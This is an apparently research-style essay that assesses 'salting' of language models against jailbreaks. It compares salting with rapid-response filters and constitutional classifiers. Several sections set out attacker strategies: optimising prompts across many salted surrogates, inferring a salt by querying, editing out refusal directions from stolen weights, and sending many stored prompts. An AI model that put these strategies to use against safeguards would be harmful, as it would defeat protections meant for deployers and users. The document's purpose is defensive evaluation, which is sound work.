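Salting is designed for attackers who have only stored prompts, and the results against them are good. With Vörös's salt, under 3% of stored GCG prompts worked. Wertheizer and colleagues cut transfer to 1.1% or less with AnchorRep, their defence based on changing a model's activations. In their tests, suffixes made for one request and reused on unrelated ones worked 51.3% of the time on the original Mistral 7B and 1.8% on the defended version.

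Stronger stored prompts succeed more often against salted models. Tan and colleagues designed their own salt, PGP-Guard, which secretly reorders and rescales a base model's weights without changing the model's answers, so that the fine-tuning that follows should alter its behaviour in a different way. Their PGP prompts, which had worked on 62.6 to 89.0% of requests against ordinary derived models, still worked on 16.4 to 33.8% against protected ones. An attacker with a few hundred such prompts would have dozens that work without adapting them.

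### Knowing the method but not the salt

An attacker who has read about a salting method can apply it to the public base model to make as many salted surrogates as their computing budget allows. Each surrogate's salt will almost certainly differ from the target's.

Tan and colleagues tested a simple version of this. The secret key in PGP-Guard specifies how to reorder and rescale the weights. The simulated attacker picked a random key, applied it to the base model, fine-tuned the result to make a surrogate, and used that to prepare prompts. Each trial took about 12 GPU-hours. The researchers ran ten trials for each of three base models and recorded the best transfer success rate (TSR) on each of five derived models. The table gives averages over those five models.

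| Base model | TSR without guessing the key | Best TSR in ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.6% | 30.8% |
| Average | 25.3% | 29.9% |

Guessing keys raised the average by less than five points, and chance may explain even that, because the best of ten noisy results is normally higher than a typical one. If each trial used 100 requests, chance alone could raise the best result by as much as six or seven points. The individual rates are not whole percentages, so the trials may have used a different number of requests, but the gain is still small enough to conclude that the guessed keys did not help the attacker.

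Tan and colleagues conclude that getting past PGP-Guard without the key is "non-trivial". That seems right for an attacker who guesses one key at a time, because there are far too many possible keys for a random guess to come close. But an attacker doesn't need the target's key if they can find prompts that work with any key. The way to look for such prompts is to prepare them on many surrogates at once.

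Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of candidate prompts are robust and each works on 90% of salted copies. The other 95% are fragile, and each works on only 10% of copies. The attacker keeps the prompts that work on every surrogate and sends them to the target.

| Surrogates a prompt must work on | Candidates that pass | Passing prompts that work on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14% |
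| 1 | 14% | 36% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 75% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 88% |

Most prompts that pass on one surrogate are fragile and happened to suit that copy, while nearly all that pass on all three are robust. If the attacker instead made ten separate attempts with one surrogate each, the prompts from each attempt would still work only about 36% of the time. If no prompts were robust, extra surrogates would not help, and the success rate would stay at 10%.

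So a salting method resists this attacker only if few prompts work across its salts. The two-dimensional illustration of rotated refusal directions suggests when that might be so. There, a harmful request scored 4 along the refusal direction and the model complied if a suffix lowered the score to 1 or less. Suppose every deployer turns the direction by the same angle t, each towards a random side. Across many surrogates the sideways parts cancel out, and what remains is the part that lies along the old direction. A suffix that pushes along this shared part works on every copy if it is strong enough:

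push needed = 3 ÷ |cos(t)|

The attacker needs a push of 3 on the original model, 6 after a turn of 60 degrees, and about 17 after a turn of 80 degrees. At exactly 90 degrees the copies have no shared part to push against, so no push is enough. Beyond 90 degrees the shared part reappears on the opposite side, and at 180 degrees a push of 3 is enough again. Real models are more complicated, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that a moderate turn would make universal suffixes harder to find without eliminating them.

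### Evidence from a malware filter

Tan and colleagues do not report an attack prepared against many guessed keys at once. The most thorough test of that idea used a different kind of model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a small open-source model that identifies file types. Gmail used it to send each attachment to the right malware scanner. If an attacker could make Magika mistake a malicious PDF for another kind of file, the PDF would go to the wrong scanner, which might miss the malware.

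The researchers adapted GCG to choose which bytes of a file to change. Gmail was running the published weights, so an attacker had direct access to the target. Changing 10 bytes succeeded about 90% of the time. The researchers then asked whether Google could stop the attack by running a private model that differed from the public one.

Retraining the model from a new random starting point lowered the attack's success rate to 35% when the attacker had a single surrogate model. When the attacker trained more surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the attack became nearly as effective as with direct access. Hiding which parts of the file the model reads worked better at first, but the success rate rose above 90% when the attacker used up to 4,096 surrogates.

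In a third attempt, the researchers fine-tuned one model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the other's, much as Vörös's salting turns activations away from a known direction. This reduced transfer from a single model. But when the attacker used the same method to produce several surrogates, the number of bytes needed for a 90% success rate fell sharply.

One defence held up. It uses a secret key to scramble each 16-byte block of a file with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before the model reads the file. The attacker trained 512 surrogate models with other keys and attacked them all together, but still had to change 50 bytes to succeed only 20% of the time. Google has since added this defence to Gmail.

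Encrypting the input with AES works better than the earlier changes because it mixes the input thoroughly and the key has a vast number of possible values. A deployer cannot simply do the same to a language model. Magika's developers can train a small classifier from scratch on scrambled files, but a derived language model relies on what its base has learned about reading ordinary text, and it would have to relearn much of that if its input were scrambled. Even for Magika, additional rounds of AES caused a significant loss of accuracy, and Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the approach would work on harder tasks.

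Attackers have one advantage with language models that they lacked with Magika. Salted surrogates all start from the same base model as the target, whereas the Magika surrogates started from different random weights. The salted surrogates should therefore be closer to the target, and prompts that work on several of them should be more likely to work on it.

On the other hand, optimising a jailbreak on many models at once is harder than changing a few bytes, and the evidence from language models is mixed. Using many randomly altered copies of a base model worked well for Wang and colleagues' images but barely helped Tan and colleagues' text prompts. However, against Llama 2 7B derivatives, GCG prompts prepared on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together did better than those prepared on Llama 2 alone (40.2% compared with 24.4%). That version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so the attacker was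 in effect using two related surrogates. The two set-ups may also have differed in other ways.

An attacker could also adapt to PGP-Guard more easily by preparing prompts on an unrelated base model, which would avoid the need to guess a key. PGP prompts prepared this way often succeeded more than 60% of the time against unprotected models, well above the 16.4 to 33.8% success rate of prompts from the matching base against PGP-Guard. The key-guessing test did not cover this approach, so testing it against PGP-Guard would be a natural next experiment.

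### Querying the salted model

An attacker who can use the salted model can refine prompts against it directly. Attacks such as PAIR need only the target's answers, so they do not depend on prompts carrying over from another model. Keeping the salt secret does not hinder these attacks, but the salt can still make them harder if it makes the model refuse more reliably.

The main evidence comes from Wertheizer and colleagues, who ran PAIR on five models with and without AnchorRep, using 100 requests each time. AnchorRep lowered PAIR's success rate by 50 percentage points on Llama 3 and by 2 to 14 on the other four models. They also tried TAP, a related method that explores several rewordings at each step and continues with the most promising. TAP's success rate fell by 14 points on Vicuna, 8 on Llama 3 and 2 on Qwen1.5, and did not change on Mistral or Phi-3. With 100 requests, a change of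 a few points could easily be due to chance.

An attacker can also infer the salt by querying the model. In the malware study, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew that the private model read hidden parts of each file but not which ones. The attacker sent test files, used the model's classifications to narrow down the possibilities, and then trained surrogate models with the most likely settings. This reduced the computing needed for the attack, although it still took more than attacking a model without hidden settings.

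A language model could leak its salt in the same way if there were few salts to choose from. Suppose there are 4,096, as there were for passwords in 1979, and the attacker has built a surrogate for each. If every test prompt works on half of the remaining surrogates, each result on the target rules out half of them, and 12 prompts identify the salt. Real answers vary between attempts, so the attacker would have to repeat each test, but the total would still be small. A deployer therefore needs a salting method that can produce a very large number of models that behave differently from one another.

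An attacker might instead train a surrogate on the target's answers. In Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment, answers to harmless questions were enough to make a surrogate more useful for preparing jailbreaks. This may work less well against salted models than it did against the unrelated models in that experiment. If a salt leaves ordinary answers unchanged, the attacker can learn little from them about the salt, or anything else they couldn't learn from the public base model. Refusals and answers to borderline questions should be more informative, but the deployer would more easily notice someone collecting thousands of them.

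Query access does not guarantee success. PAIR, for example, failed against Tan and colleagues' Llama 2 7B derivatives. An attacker can also combine queries with transfer by preparing prompts on salted surrogates, then querying the target to find which ones work. This takes fewer queries than a search from scratch, and a defence that does well against each approach separately may do worse against the combination.

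### Holding the salted weights

Some attackers will have the salted weights. A thief or an insider might copy them, and a developer who publishes a salted model gives them to everyone. The attacker can then develop jailbreaks directly on the target, so they don't need to transfer from another model. Vörös doesn't report trying this on his salted models.

Wertheizer and colleagues attacked their defended models directly. They used PAIR, TAP and three attacks that require the model's weights: GCG, AutoDAN and an embedding attack. AutoDAN evolves plausible-sounding prompts and keeps those that make a harmful answer most probable. The embedding attack optimises the model's input vectors and does not have to produce any text. The table shows how AnchorRep changed each attack's success rate, in percentage points.

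| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | Phi-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0 | −36 | −32 | −32 | −12 |
| AutoDAN | −4 | −74 | −38 | 0 | −12 |
| Embedding attack | −28 | −42 | −6 | −4 | −8 |

AnchorRep lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations of five attacks and five models, and never raised it. Four of those reductions were four points or less, so 17 is a safer count of cases where the defence made a difference.

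GCG succeeded on no more than 2% of requests against any of the defended models, a lower rate than salting alone would lead one to expect. If AnchorRep had only moved the model's weaknesses, GCG would have found them in their new place. The rate is probably low partly because AnchorRep also trains the model to refuse, which strengthens the model whether or not the attacker knows about the change.

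However, this GCG attack may have been weak. Judging from the figures, it succeeded on about 32% of requests against the undefended Vicuna, whereas Zou and colleagues reported 99% on a Vicuna model. Some of the gap is because Zou and colleagues counted successes more leniently, but a longer or better-tuned search might also have broken more of the defended models.

Wertheizer and colleagues checked every apparent jailbreak of a defended model by hand and did not count answers with no usable content as successes. Some defended models had responded to harmful requests with fluent nonsense, such as instructions involving an invented "Cerebro-Reader 3000". Rejecting these answers is reasonable, but if the undefended models' answers were not checked in the same way, the reductions in the table are too large.

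The embedding attack still succeeded on 40 to 88% of requests against the two 14-billion-parameter models, which shows that they can still give harmful answers. The attack matters little for a company whose customers can only type text, but it is a real weakness for a model with published weights.

### Undoing a secret change to the weights

A deployer might hope that secretly rearranging the weights, as PGP-Guard does, would at least hide the original model from a thief. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) examines a related scheme in which a server periodically changes its weights without altering the model's behaviour, so that fragments stolen at different times do not fit together.

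The scheme works on the part of a language model that determines which earlier words the model attends to. This part uses two weight matrices, but the result depends only on their product. If the matrices were single numbers, 2 and 3, the defender could replace them with 4 and 1.5 and the product would still be 6. The thief never sees the original pair, but can calculate the product and split it in a standard way, such as into two equal factors of √6. Every disguised version then gives the same pair. For real matrices, Brown and colleagues use singular value decomposition to bring the weights into a common form.

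The recovered weights need some further training before they work as a layer. When the researchers moved one layer from Qwen2.5 1.5B into a smaller Qwen model, a few dozen training steps were enough. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so they have not shown that a thief could easily undo the disguise throughout a model.

Someone who holds a complete set of salted weights can jailbreak that copy without undoing the salting, because it is already a working model. Recovering the key matters if the deployer has used it elsewhere. Tan and colleagues concede that an attacker with a protected model's weights could calculate a close approximation to its key. If a company builds ten products with one key, a leak of one product's weights could expose the other nine, so each product should have its own salt, for the same reason that each password does.

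An attacker who has the weights can also remove refusals by editing out the refusal direction. A salt that rotates this direction offers no obvious protection, because the attacker can calculate the new direction from the salted model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this kind of edit on models trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. With one such defence, SEAM, plain harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B succeeded at most 2% of the time before the edit and 73 to 96% of the time after it, depending on the list of requests. The researchers also trained models to withstand the edit itself, which on Gemma 3 1B lowered the success rate from 93% to 49% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 11%. None of the defences they tested lowered the rate to that of an unedited model. These figures are somewhat generous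 to the attacker, who could try up to 96 edits on the 8-billion-parameter model and count a request as successful if any of them worked.

### Attacks in ordinary language

Unlike GCG suffixes, many jailbreaks are ordinary sentences that present a harmful request as fiction, research or a game. These may work because of their meaning, which related and unrelated models will interpret in much the same way. Salting has to preserve a model's ability to interpret ordinary language, so these jailbreaks may work just as well on a salted model.

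Several earlier results suggest that some jailbreak prompts would still transfer between salted copies of a model. Templates written for ChatGPT worked on other developers' models, and fine-tuning did little to stop role-play or translation attacks in Tan and colleagues' experiment. In Chang and colleagues' study, about 59% of reliable prompts transferred even between models that shared neither weights nor training text. To lower that figure, a salt would have to make two copies of one model differ more than those separately trained models did.

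Wertheizer and colleagues' defence, AnchorRep, lowered TAP's success rate on Llama 3 only from 50% to 42%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They similarly suggest that attacks that change a request's meaning need not pass through the part of the activation space that AnchorRep alters.

That explanation does not fit the other results well. PAIR also rewords requests in ordinary language, yet AnchorRep lowered PAIR's success rate on the same model by 50 points. AutoDAN's prompts are meant to read naturally too, and its success rate fell by 74 points on Mistral. TAP may do better than PAIR because it tries more rewordings, in which case the amount of searching matters as well as the kind of language.

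PGP is another exception. Tan and colleagues tested its prompts with a perplexity filter, which did not reduce PGP's success rate for any of the eight base models, so by that measure the prompts read like natural text. PGP-Guard still stopped well over half of them.

Whether salting stops a prompt may therefore depend more on how the attacker found it than on how it reads. PGP and AutoDAN both use a model's weights to choose among natural-sounding prompts, so they can end up with wording that suits that model. A template that people have copied and tried on many products has, in effect, been roughly tested on many surrogates, and it has kept working across models that differ far more than a salted copy differs from its original. If this is right, salting will protect best against prompts optimised on a single base model and least against the well-tried templates that most people use. Running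 a collection of public templates against salted and unsalted copies of the same model would test this with little effort.

### What a salting claim should have to pass

Nasr and colleagues aimed only to make the Gmail filter hard enough to fool that attackers would have no reason to target it rather than other parts of the system. The same standard should apply to salting. A salt that stops only stored prompts could still be worth having, as long as its designers state that limit and report what each kind of attacker can do.

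A convincing test would start with many salted copies of one base model. The experimenters would keep several as targets and let the attacker, who knows the full method, make other copies with new salts. The number of copies the attacker makes should vary, because most of the defences in the malware study looked better than they were when the attacker had only one surrogate. The figures in this table are suggestions.

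| Attacker | Prepares prompts on | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Has stored prompts | The unsalted base model | None |
| Knows the method | 1, 4, 16 and 64 salted surrogates together | None |
| Can use the product | The same surrogates, then the target | 20, 100 and 500 per request |
| Holds the weights | The target itself | Unlimited |

Each attacker should use several types of attack, including at least one gradient-based suffix attack (PGP or similar), a program that rewords requests, and templates written by people. The attacker should also be free to prepare prompts on a different base model. The harmful requests must not overlap with those used to train the salt.

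The query budget is essential because a low success rate means little if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each new prompt has a 2% chance of working on a given request, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 33% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Anyone who claims that salting reduces attack success to 2% should state whether that is the rate per prompt or the share of requests the attacker eventually gets answered.

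Every row also needs a control group of copies fine-tuned on the same data without the salt. If 64 surrogates raise the success rate on salted targets to the level of the controls, the salt protects only against attackers who don't know about it. If the rate levels off well below the controls, keeping the salt secret gives some protection. The experimenters should use enough requests to tell these outcomes apart, because even no successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

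## What salting costs attackers and deployers

A salt that attackers can bypass may still be worth using if bypassing it costs them more than they would gain. If a jailbreak costs C to prepare and works on N deployments, the cost per deployment is C/N. With perfect salts, a prompt prepared for one deployment never works on another, so the attacker must spend C on each.

In this hypothetical example, a jailbreak takes 10 GPU-hours to prepare, a GPU-hour costs $3, and 1,000 companies have deployed models derived from the same base. For the last row of the table, suppose the attacker can find a prompt that works with any salt by preparing it on 64 salted surrogates. Each surrogate takes 12 GPU-hours, as in the key-guessing trials by Tan and colleagues.

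| Situation | Total cost | Cost per deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No salts | $30 | 3 cents |
| A different perfect salt for each deployment | $30,000 | $30 |
| 50 perfect salts, each shared by 20 deployments | $1,500 | $1.50 |
| Different salts, but one prompt works with all of them | $2,304 | $2.30 |

Perfect salts multiply the total cost by 1,000, but attacking any one deployment still costs only $30. The higher total would deter someone who wants to misuse as many chatbots as possible, but not someone who wants a bank's customer records. Password salts similarly do little against an attacker who wants one particular account.

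Salting also adds nothing to the cost of an attack that already has to start from scratch on each target. If finding a working prompt costs 20 cents in queries per deployment, attacking all 1,000 deployments costs $200 with or without salts, unless the salts also make the models better at refusing.

### How many stored prompts an attacker needs

Real salts are imperfect. In the experiment by Vörös, 2.75% of stored prompts still worked on the salted Llama 2. That average sounds reassuring, but an attacker can send more than one prompt. If each prompt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K prompts works is:

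chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The table compares that rate with 1.1%, the highest transfer rate in the main test of AnchorRep by Wertheizer and colleagues, and with 18.2%, the rate for PGP prompts against PGP-Guard on Llama 2 7B.

| Stored prompts sent | p = 1.1% | p = 2.75% | p = 18.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.75% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 24% | 87% |
| 25 | 24% | 50% | 99% |
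| 100 | 67% | 94% | nearly 100% |

So 25 prompts give an attacker about even odds against Vörös's salt, and 100 make success very likely.

Prompts are unlikely to be independent, though. Many of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected were variations on the same texts, which will tend to fail together. If 100 stored prompts are ten versions each of ten texts, and all versions of a text succeed or fail together, they are equivalent to only ten independent prompts. At p = 2.75%, the chance that at least one works is then 24% instead of 94%.

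Salted copies may also differ in quality. An average success rate of 2.75% could mean that every copy complies with a few prompts, or that a few badly salted copies comply with all of them and the rest with none. If the bad copies account for all the successes, an attacker gains nothing by sending more prompts to a good copy, but one who sends a single prompt to 1,000 targets would still succeed on about 27. Vörös gives only one rate for each base model, which doesn't show how much copies vary.

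The formula also counts any success, but an attacker may want the answer to one particular request. GCG suffixes are often optimised for a single request, so eight working prompts may produce eight answers the attacker doesn't need. How well a suffix works on other requests depends heavily on the model. Reused suffixes rarely worked on Llama 3.2 1B, but they worked about half the time on the undefended Mistral 7B that Wertheizer and colleagues tested. On Mistral, the rate hardly changed with the subject of the original or new request, or with how thoroughly the suffix had been optimised. A few suffixes would probably have been enough for most requests to Mistral.

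Deployers can limit how many prompts an attacker can send. If a deployer suspends an account after five suspicious prompts, an attacker with a 2.75% chance of success per prompt has a 13% chance of succeeding before the suspension. The attacker can open more accounts, but each one adds to the cost.

### Who can salt a model

Vörös's salt and AnchorRep use a loss computed from the model's activations, and PGP-Guard rewrites the weights. These methods are available to an organisation that holds the weights, but usually not to a company that rents access to a hosted model.

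Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's service for GPT-4 as an example. Such services generally accept training examples but not a new loss function, so customers get ordinary fine-tuning, which left roughly half the stored jailbreak prompts working in Vörös's test.

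Customers can also write their own system prompts, but these do little against strong stored prompts. Tan and colleagues tested two methods that add safety instructions or examples to the model's context. The methods lowered PGP's success rate by only 1.8 to 5 percentage points on derivatives of four base models.

A customer who builds on an open model could train a salt as a LoRA adapter on its own machines and upload it to a cloud provider. Jaiswal and colleagues note that large cloud providers store and run LoRA adapters that customers supply. Only a closed model's provider can salt it, and the provider would need a different variant for each customer to get the full benefit.

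### Running a variant for every customer

Giving every customer a full copy of the model would be expensive. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that a model with 200 billion parameters takes about 200 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Five hundred copies would need 100 terabytes. An adapter is typically about 1% of the model's size, so 500 adapters would need 1 terabyte and could share one copy of the model.

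Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, showed how to run many adapters this way. If x is the input to a layer, W the shared weight matrix, and A and B the two thin matrices in a customer's adapter, the layer computes:

output = xW + xAB

Most of the computation is in xW, which uses the same weights for every customer, so the server can compute it for many customers' requests together. It then adds each customer's xAB separately. The server keeps the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those needed for the current batch of requests. Sheng and colleagues report that S-LoRA can serve thousands of adapters from a single GPU with a small overhead. In a public demonstration, *LoRA Land* (2024), one A100 GPU ran 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B for thousands of users.

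Adapters can slow a model down by more than the increase in multiplications would suggest. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter adds 0.4% more multiplications and a rank-128 adapter adds about 6%. Yet Jaiswal and colleagues found that Llama 7B took 2.7 times as long to process a 2,000-token prompt with the larger adapter as with the smaller one. Splitting the model across eight GPUs cut the difference to about 20%.

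Mixing adapter sizes also slows responses, because the software works at the pace of the largest adapter in the batch. When rank-8 and rank-128 adapters shared a server, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token of a rank-8 answer rose by 84%. A provider could avoid this by making all its salts the same size, but sizes may still vary if customers have their own adapters. For example, adding a rank-32 salt to a rank-8 adapter can produce a correction of rank 40.

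Companies already run adapters on a large scale. One, which Jaiswal and colleagues call "Company X", had more than a thousand in production in October 2025. These adapters tailor models to particular services and customers' data, and the paper does not mention using them as salts. Vörös also names no provider that gives each customer a separate salt.

### Training and testing the variants

Training a salt can take little compute. Wertheizer and colleagues trained AnchorRep in 15 to 30 minutes per model on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, producing an adapter of 50 to 100 megabytes. If the owner merges the adapter into the weights, the model runs as fast as before. Training a thousand such adapters would take 250 to 500 GPU-hours, while the attacker in the hypothetical example would need 10,000. This comparison assumes that the thousand adapters would stop prompts from carrying over between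 copies, which the AnchorRep experiments did not test.

The training time also excludes the search for good settings, which took substantially more computing. In AnchorRep, a weight controls how strongly training pushes the model's activations away from another model's, and the best value differs from model to model. The table shows the effect of changing this weight on Mistral 7B. The last column gives the change in how often the model refused harmless requests that sound harmful.

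| Repulsion weight | Transferred jailbreaks that worked | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| 0 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

The other three settings resisted jailbreaks slightly better than the chosen one, but only by making the model much less useful. The wrong learning rate can also damage a model. Mistral gave garbled answers to 30 to 100% of harmless requests at the rate that suited most models.

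A provider with a thousand variants has to worry about the occasional bad one. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained each of their five models on several random selections of harmful prompts, and the attack success rate never exceeded 5%. That is encouraging, but they report only attack success rates for these runs, not whether over-refusal stayed equally stable.

If the provider checked every variant for over-refusal with 1,320 requests, as many as Wertheizer and colleagues used in their main test, it would have to generate 1.32 million answers, which is manageable with an automated judge. Checking how well each variant resists new jailbreaks is harder, because the deployer has to attack it and use about the same C as a real attacker. In the example, that would take 10,000 GPU-hours, at least 20 times as many as training the salts.

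The provider could test a random sample instead. If 300 variants all pass, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole set would fail. But a sample can miss bad variants that some customers have, so the provider would still want a quick check of every variant and a way for customers to report unusual refusals. It would also have to repeat this testing whenever it updated the base model.

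### Replacing a leaked salt

If a salt leaks, the deployer has to train and test a new one, then switch the customer over to it. Switching is easy with adapters. The server software behind *LoRA Land*, for example, loads an adapter when a request for it arrives, so the provider does not have to restart the model.

Replacing a PGP-Guard key is slower. The deployer applies the key before fine-tuning, so a new key appears to require fine-tuning again. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model took Tan and colleagues about 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or 6 GPU-hours. Applying a new key to the finished model would be quicker but would not block jailbreaks, because the transformation leaves all of the model's answers unchanged.

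Even a properly replaced salt may not restore the original protection, because the attacker still has the old model, which is similar to the new one and could be a good surrogate. The nearest evidence is the key-guessing test, where prompts prepared under one PGP-Guard key worked on another about 30% of the time in the best of ten attempts. An attacker with stolen weights might do better, because the surrogates in that test lacked the target's fine-tuning data, while the stolen model would have been trained on the same data as its replacement.

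Deployers often won't know that a salt has leaked, which is a reason to replace salts on a schedule. Monthly replacement would also limit how long attackers could use jailbreaks they developed by querying the product, if those jailbreaks failed on the next salt. The deployer would then have to pay for testing every month.

### Blocking reported jailbreaks

Filters can also reduce how long a stored prompt keeps working, without any change to the model's weights. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well a deployer could block a new type of jailbreak after seeing very few examples of it. They used six jailbreak strategies, including PAIR, requests written in code and conversations that become harmful gradually.

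For each jailbreak strategy, the researchers gave a language model an observed jailbreak and had it write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They used these imitations to train a classifier that checks prompts before they reach the main model. With one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts of the same type. It fell by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions, such as prompts that used a different code. These results are averages over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

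The classifier hardly increased refusals of ordinary requests, but its training data included ordinary requests from WildChat, which the researchers also used to measure refusals. They acknowledge that this probably helped. The six strategies did not include GCG suffixes, so the results cannot be compared directly with those for salting.

An attacker can reuse one jailbreak against many companies that share a base model, but rapid blocking with a shared filter lets one report protect all of them. Someone has to notice the jailbreak first, and Peng, Michael and colleagues assume that the deployer can recognise harmful answers after sending them. Rapid blocking may therefore miss a stored prompt that an attacker uses only once, or on a product that nobody monitors, whereas salting can stop a prompt that no defender has seen.

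### Classifiers that watch the conversation

Later systems check the answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about what is allowed. The deployer can change the rules and retrain the classifiers when a new threat appears. The answer classifier reduces the success of several common attacks, including GCG. It can do so without recognising GCG's suffix, because the harmful answer looks much the same whatever prompt produced it.

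The original system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could also evade it by scattering a request through a longer text or by getting the model to disguise its answer. They replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the prompt and answer together.

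To reduce computing, the researchers then added a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations the main model has already computed. The probe checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier. In a silent trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the combined system flagged 0.05% of requests. It needed 3.5% as much computing as the researchers' version of the older design. If that version also added 23% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1%.

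People made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system, over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight. Attempts on the older design found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 tries, and the same rate would have produced about 3.7 in the new system. If the two systems were equally easy to break, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence that the new system is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

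These tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company worried about leaked customer records or fraud would need classifiers for those problems. Even so, the results make classifiers a strong alternative to salting. They protect against new jailbreaks as well as stored ones, and people have tested them far more thoroughly. A provider can also put the same classifier in front of every customer, but then a prompt that gets past it for one customer will probably get past it for others.

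A deployer can also use both defences, as Vörös recommends. Suppose, hypothetically, that a classifier misses 5% of the attacker's stored prompts and the salted model complies with 2.75% of those. If the two defences fail independently, each prompt has about a 0.14% chance of working, and an attacker who tries 100 prompts has a 13% chance of at least one success, compared with 94% against salting alone. The benefit will be smaller if the prompts that evade the classifier are also the ones that work on the salted model. If the classifier is a probe that reads activations, the provider might have to train and test a separate probe for every salted copy, because salting changes the activations.
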